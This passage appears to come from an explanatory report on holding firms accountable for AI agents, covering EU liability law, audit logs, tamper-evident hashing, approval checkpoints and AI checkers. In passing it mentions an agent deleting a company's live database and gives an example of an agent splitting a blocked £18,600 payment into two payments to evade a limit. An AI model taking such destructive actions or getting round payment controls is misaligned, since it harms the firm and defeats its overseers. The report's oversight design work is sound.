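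The agent that closed the florist's alert probably isn't high-risk either. Annex III does not list a bank's monitoring for money laundering, and its entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. In health insurance, Annex III covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that refused claims as Cigna's doctors did.

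The categories reflect how seriously a system could affect people's safety and rights, not how hard it is to check its decisions. A wrongly closed money-laundering alert is among the hardest agent errors to detect, yet the AI Act's logging requirements do not appear to cover it. A bank could still ask its vendor to meet Articles 12 and 14 voluntarily.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They also note that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. The postponement, which came after their paper, gives the office more time to write some.

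### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses evidence that the other side holds. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A person harmed by a defective product can claim against the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

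Suppose a family tells an AI agent to tidy their online storage, and it deletes ten years of photographs. The family can't access the agent's log. If they present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the agent was defective.

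The log may not be enough if nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume the defect, the link or both. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. English criminal courts instead presume that the computer worked correctly. Castleton's case was civil, but he too would have been much better off if a plausible claim had entitled him to Fujitsu's records.

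But the Directive would not have covered the debt that the Post Office claimed from him. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes or purely financial loss. So the customer who was refused £84, the shopper with the gold sneakers and the manufacturer that paid a fraudster £18,600 could not claim under it. A business whose agent deleted its live database, as Replit's did, could not claim either, both because it is a company and because the data were professional.

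The claim is also mainly against whoever made or supplied the agent. A bank that only uses a vendor's agent is not its manufacturer. The Directive also doesn't require anyone to create a log. It can give the family access to the manufacturer's records, but if the manufacturer kept none, the family must rely on the presumption for complex cases.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with AI evidence in other civil claims, but withdrew it in February 2025. Bauer concludes that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human backup behind an AI system is real. The complaints desk's agreement with the vendor therefore matters more than either EU law, because it determines whether the manager can open the log.

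### The human overseer as a liability sponge

Both the UK and the EU rely on a person to supervise the system. The legal scholar Melanie Fink objects that human overseers can each become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Her objection resembles Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. A bank could train an employee, give her formal authority to override the agent and then send her 300 of its decisions a day to review. If she approved a bad one, the bank would have a record of her training and approval, while the vendor and the executive who set her workload might avoid scrutiny.

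One argument for holding a named person responsible is that otherwise nobody has a strong reason to demand evidence. A vendor has little to gain from opening its logs if no customer insists, and a firm may save money by not asking. But a senior manager who could be fined has a reason to refuse an untested product. The Abarca case partly supports this argument, because the PRA punished him for failing to press for evidence, not just for being in charge when the platform failed. The case does not show that managers have demanded more evidence since. Some may have collected more letters of assurance, which would protect them without showing whether the product worked.

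Fink's objection is strongest against naming the employee who approves the decisions, and the reply to it works best for a senior manager. The employee, who has 96 seconds for each decision, cannot renegotiate the vendor's contract or hire more reviewers. The reasonable steps test would give her some protection, since it is based on what someone in her position could do, but it applies to senior managers and does not stop her employer from blaming her. A senior manager can delay the launch, limit the agent to small refunds or insist on access to its log. If she has none of these powers in practice, naming her would only shift the blame to a more senior person who cannot control the agent either.

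## What organisations can do

A senior manager who can delay an agent's launch still has to decide what to ask the vendor for, and public documents about agents are a poor guide. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recorded which controls a reader could clearly identify in 63 such documents: 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. The agent's use of tools was clear in 40 documents and monitoring records in 37. Only six made clear where an agent would pause before a consequential step. Four described an independent check on the agent's work, and two described a way to undo or repair an action. One described a way for people to challenge an action, but it was about AI in general and did not describe an agent.

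Under the strict coding rules, retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and calling the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check. Another 40 documents mentioned checkpoints but left out details such as when the review would take place.

These counts measure only what is public. A bank may have careful checkpoints that it never publishes, and a research paper about tool use has little reason to discuss complaints. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that describe in detail how agents run, so their sample is not representative, and one person did the coding. The counts still suggest which controls a buyer will probably have to ask about.

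### From permission to challenge

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. In the coffee machine case, permission is the rule that let the agent pay £180 without asking. The action is the agent's instruction to the payment system, and the trace is the record linking that instruction to the customer's message and the returns policy. A checkpoint would have been a pause before the payment. Validation means checking the result against evidence that did not come from the agent, such as the courier's report. Recovery would mean getting the £180 back if the claim was false. Contestation is a way for someone, such as a courier whom the shop bills for the damage, to dispute the decision.

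The stages have to connect for the same action. The shop might have a full log, a checkpoint for large refunds and a complaints form, and still leave the courier unable to complain because the form requires a customer login. Not every action needs all seven stages. An agent that only looks up an order changes nothing, so there is nothing to recover.

### Limiting authority to what someone can check

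In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research published up to August 2026. They conclude that evidence of what agents can do has grown faster than evidence that anyone can verify the results, meaning check them against something other than the model's own account. They would give an agent more authority only where the firm can trace the agent's information, limit its powers, detect failures and recover from them. They present this as a rule of thumb, not a tested threshold.

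Under this rule, the shop's agent could refund an unopened return once the warehouse scanner had recorded the parcel, because the agent does not control the scanner. If a customer reported that a machine had arrived cracked, the agent could recommend a refund, or pay only up to a sum the shop can afford to lose. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, an article based on interviews with industry practitioners, makes a similar distinction between tasks within one job. An agent could settle small invoice discrepancies by itself, while a process outside its control verifies any change to a supplier's bank details.

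This caution leaves staff with the difficult cases, which take the longest. The shop may also relax its limits on weak evidence. After six months without complaints, it might raise the agent's limit to £500, although customers whom the agent overpaid would not have complained. The firm also needs a limit on the total if the agent can pay twice, as with the $199 sneakers.

Some work may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) suggests that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead. CISA (2026), which co-wrote the guidance, lists accountability gaps among the risks of agents. The shop could refund every claim under £10 without looking at photographs. It would lose some money to false claims, but nobody would have to explain how an agent had judged a picture of a broken mug.

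### What a usable record contains

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict on an agent's action. They propose five properties, which the £18,600 supplier payment can illustrate:

- Action recoverability means that the record has enough detail to reconstruct each action that matters. An entry showing that the agent changed the supplier's bank details is inadequate if it omits the old and new account numbers.
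- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers. If the payment system blocked £18,600 and the agent then sent two payments of £9,300, an auditor who saw only the successful payments would miss the evasion.
- Policy checkability means that the record contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule. If the firm requires a telephone call before anyone changes bank details, the record needs an entry for the call.
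- Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace the action back through every tool, agent and person involved, to whoever asked for it.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody could have altered the record without leaving a sign.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. A firm should therefore write down its rules before designing the log. The result covers only rules that software can apply, so it would not help decide whether a hairline crack in the drip tray counts as damage.

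Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Because Aegis sits between the agent and its tools, it can also keep an independent record. In the test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The team was testing its own tool on a set of attacks chosen for the test, and says independent replication would strengthen its case. Aegis recorded which agent made a call more reliably than it recorded the chain of delegation behind the call. Like any such program, it can record only the actions that pass through it.

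### How tamper-evident logs work

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, the short codes that also tie an AP2 payment mandate to a basket. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 in the shop's log records the £180 refund. If someone later changes £180 to £80, the hash of entry 41 changes and no longer matches the one in entry 42. To hide this, they would have to change the hash in entry 42, which would break the link to entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

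Nian and colleagues rank this second of three levels of protection. The weakest is a log that only lets users add entries, and the strongest is one with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the firm's own system.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a log for agents that run on a person's own computer and acknowledges that anyone with full administrative access could stop the program, alter the stored data and rebuild the log. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The auditor could then detect a rebuilt log because its hashes would differ. If the shop sends a hash every hour, an insider could still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed.

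Zhang arranges the hashes in a tree, which makes it easier to prove that one entry belongs to the log. The program hashes the entries, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until one hash remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The shop could prove to an ombudsman that the refund entry was in its log without showing him any other customer's entry.

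Like a signature, a tamper-evident log cannot show that an entry such as "photo checked" is true. It also cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Du and Chen partly address the problem of missing entries by having each message cite the earlier messages it acts on. If a payment message cites an approval that is not in the log, an auditor can see that something is missing.

A chain of hashes also would not have revealed the transactions that Fujitsu staff inserted into Horizon, because adding an entry at the end of a log breaks no links. Signing each branch's transactions with a key that only the branch held would have distinguished them from Fujitsu's.

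### An evidence file for each consequential action

A log records events in order, but someone judging one decision needs everything relevant to it in one place. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a firm followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. A log entry such as "Approved, 14:02" is evidence of the first kind. The paper proposes a file with six parts: the decision's context, its logic, its links to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing.

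For the refused £84 complaint, the context would include the customer's original message and the policy in force when she was charged. The logic would include the model version and the rules the agent applied. The links would show that the answer depended on the telephone archive, and the override record would show whether an employee changed or approved the refusal. Ordinary software should assemble the file from the source systems, because an agent that writes its own file may leave out the document it failed to open. The software should also copy the evidence at the time, because links can expire, as the one to the coffee machine photograph did.

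Full files for every action would be expensive to store and would hold a lot of personal data. Solozobov allows for lightweight, sampled and full versions, so a bank could keep a short entry for a change of address and a full file for a refused complaint. It is uncertain whether agents can produce such files. In his analysis, software with fixed rules could complete five of the six parts by design, but AI agents could not fully complete any, partly because their decisions are spread across several models and tools. He is an independent researcher and did not test working systems.

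### Checkpoints, delays and reversible actions

An approval checkpoint works only if it comes before the step that is hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo point out that asking for approval after a payment comes too late. They also criticise vague requests such as "shall I proceed?" and want the screen to show the exact effect of the action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Singapore's official guidance on agents. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework calls for human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

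Each checkpoint takes an employee's time and makes somebody wait. When there are too many, people approve requests out of habit, and the approval experiment showed that people miss unsafe requests even when they have the full log. A firm gets more from one well-designed checkpoint before an £18,600 payment than from twenty before routine steps.

A delay gives people time to object. The manufacturer could hold the first payment to any new account for two days and call the supplier on the old number to say that its details have changed. The supplier may be annoyed by the wait, but would find out about the fraud before the payment left. Without the call, the delay would achieve little, because the supplier would have no reason to object.

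Making actions reversible is often better still, provided that the firm considers effects outside its own software. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring an old version of a file does not retract a message that has already been sent. The shop can cancel a replacement order before it ships, but after that it can only ask for the machine back. Shi and DiFranzo would require more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

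The bank should treat closing a money-laundering alert as hard to reverse. An analyst can reopen the alert with a click, but by then the florist's money may have left the country. Delaying the closure would not help much, because nobody outside the bank knows about the alert and can object.

### Redoing a sample and planting errors

A firm can estimate how often an agent is wrong by having a reviewer redo a random sample of finished cases from the source documents. The reviewer should not see the agent's answer until she has reached her own. Rerunning the same agent is not enough, because it may repeat its mistake.

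Reperformance takes as much work per case as doing the case by hand, and finding rare errors requires large samples, as the arithmetic for money-laundering alerts showed. A firm cannot do it without the original documents. The reviewer may also share the agent's misunderstanding. Reviewers from the Commonwealth Bank team that believed it need not report a customer again within three months would have confirmed closures based on the same mistake. Someone from outside the team should therefore redo a few cases.

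Organisations can plant errors to test the reviewer rather than the agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that people who approve 99% of an agent's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but by itself it proves no more than the developers' 97% acceptance rate did. Suppose a bank plants 60 wrong refusals among the complaints that its employee reviews over three months, and she catches 45. Her detection rate is 75%, although with only 60 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 84%.

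Someone has to write convincing errors and make sure that none of them takes effect, because a planted refusal that reached a customer would wrongly turn that customer down. The results apply only to the kinds of error in the test, and the employee may learn to recognise the planted ones. She may also feel tricked, so the bank should tell her in advance that it runs such tests.

### Owners, vendors and people outside the firm

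These measures need someone who can act on the results. Hvizdalova says that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be running, and ITPro adds that the owner must be able to change the workflow or suspend it. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, an effective overseer needs the ability to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act and knowledge of the procedure for escalating and correcting problems. The manager of the complaints desk has two lines of text to go on, so she lacks at least an understanding of the situation.

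A firm can test whether the owner can stop the agent by asking her to switch it off on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long it takes. The exercise would also show whether enough staff are available to take over the agent's work. If she needs a vendor's permission or a director's signature, she does not have the power to stop it herself. Ownership takes up part of her week, and the firm has to accept that she will sometimes stop a working agent for no good reason. The arrangement fails when warnings do not reach her, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, or when the firm names her mainly to have someone to blame.

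Jenkins and colleagues note that another company may control the logs an overseer needs. The contract with the vendor should therefore specify:

- which events and documents the log contains, and how long the vendor keeps them;
- how quickly the firm can obtain them, or preferably that it receives its own copy continuously;
- who at the vendor can alter or delete entries;
- when the vendor must tell the firm that it has changed the model;
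- what happens to the records if the contract ends or the vendor goes out of business.

A vendor may charge more for these terms or refuse them, and a right of access is of little use if the log contains hardly anything. Before signing, the manager could ask the vendor for the complete record of one refund from a trial run and try to judge from it whether the refund was right.

People outside the firm need a way to challenge the result. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote, naming who reviews challenges, and keeping the evidence long enough for the affected person to discover the problem. People who never used the agent, such as the courier, should also be able to bring a challenge. Reviewing challenges takes staff time, and some will be unfounded. The process fails if the firm sends challenges back to the agent that made the decision,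 or if the affected person gives up.

### The measures applied to three actions

The table shows how a firm might combine the measures. The limits are illustrative.

| | Refund for a damaged coffee machine | Supplier payment to a changed account | Closure of a money-laundering alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Photograph, order, courier's report, returns policy, bank's record of the payment | Original email and invoice, old and new account details, proof of delivery, note of a call to a number already on file | Transactions, last year's deposits, ownership of the foreign company, list of the agent's searches |
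| Who checks | A complaints employee | A finance employee, after a colleague has made the call | An investigator who has not seen the agent's conclusion |
| Before or after the action | After, on a random sample; before, if the refund exceeds £200 | Before every first payment to a new account | After, on a random sample and a larger share of riskier closures; before, for customers the bank has already reported |
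| When the agent must stop | The photograph is missing or unclear, the refund exceeds £200, or the customer has had another refund that month | The account details have changed and no employee has recorded the call | Data are missing, the owner of the foreign company is unknown, or the bank has reported the customer before |

The shop can check most refunds afterwards because a mistake costs it no more than £200. The manufacturer should check in advance because it may never recover its £18,600, and one telephone call would probably expose the fraud. The bank would lose most of the benefit of the agent if an investigator approved every closure, but wrong closures are rarely discovered unless someone looks for them, so the bank depends on the random sample more than the shop does.

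### Tested and untested measures

Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between a control that a firm has documented, one that somebody has observed working, and one that changes the outcome. Few of these measures have been shown to change outcomes. The approval experiment measured how better screens affected people's decisions, though with only 80 volunteers. Aegis blocked attacks in its developers' own tests. Zhang tested his log against simulated tampering and measured a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action. His results show that such logs are practical, but not that they lead to better decisions.

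Organisations can work out some benefits of safeguards by logic or arithmetic. If the payment system enforces a £50 limit on refunds, no single refund can lose more than £50. Likewise, the chance that a random sample contains an error does not depend on what kind of agent made the error. But finding out how many errors a reviewer will recognise in that sample requires measurement.

Evidence files, delays, named owners, vendor contracts and routes for challenge are still proposals for AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo say they did not evaluate the controls they recommend. A bank could test evidence files by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. It should also compare how long each half takes, since a longer file could slow reviewers down without helping them.

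### Privacy, cost and a second AI

One objection to fuller records is that they expose customers and turn into surveillance of staff. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. A firm could use a record of how long an employee keeps each file open to discover that she has too little time, or to discipline her for being slow. Shi and DiFranzo want firms to collect only what a dispute would require rather than log everything, to limit access by role and to set dates for deletion.

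The firm can also separate the log from the private material. If the log contains only a hash of the customer's photograph, the shop can delete the photograph after a year without breaking the chain. But nobody could then use the log to judge whether the machine was cracked. Hashing also gives little protection to short data such as a postcode, because anyone can hash every postcode and look for a match. Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy protections would preserve enough detail for an audit. The firm therefore has to decide how long customers have to dispute a decision, and keep personal data until then.

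A firm can check some of an agent's decisions and still save time. Suppose a bank receives 300 complaints a day and each takes an employee ten minutes, or 50 hours in total. If people redo 15 of the agent's decisions at random and carefully review 20 consequential ones before they take effect, the checking takes just under six hours. The bank still saves about 44 hours a day, and in 20 working days it builds up a random sample of 300. If every decision needs a full review, as some medical refusals may, checking does remove the savings. The firm can then use the agent to gather documents and let a person decide, or stop doing the work.

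Firms may hope to avoid this cost by having a second AI check the first, but Shi and DiFranzo warn that the checker can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context, evidence and objective. Suppose a bank's agent gets 40 of 1,000 complaints wrong, and the checker caught 90% of other systems' mistakes in tests. At that rate it would miss four of the 40, but it might miss 32 if it reads the agent's summary and is misled by the same omission. The checker's usefulness depends on how well it detects this agent's mistakes, and its general accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

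Using a different company's model might reduce the overlap, but not if both models read the same incomplete file. Giving the checker different evidence should help more. In the £84 complaint, the checker could search the telephone archive itself instead of reading the agent's note that it had found nothing. For some checks, ordinary software is better than a second AI. A few lines of code can compare the supplier's new account number with the old one, and a persuasive email will not change the result.

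The bank can measure the overlap by mixing mistakes that people found through reperformance with correct decisions and giving both to the checker. Without the correct decisions, a checker that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A checker that catches only half the mistakes could still help choose which cases a person should examine, as long as the bank keeps sampling the cases the checker passes.
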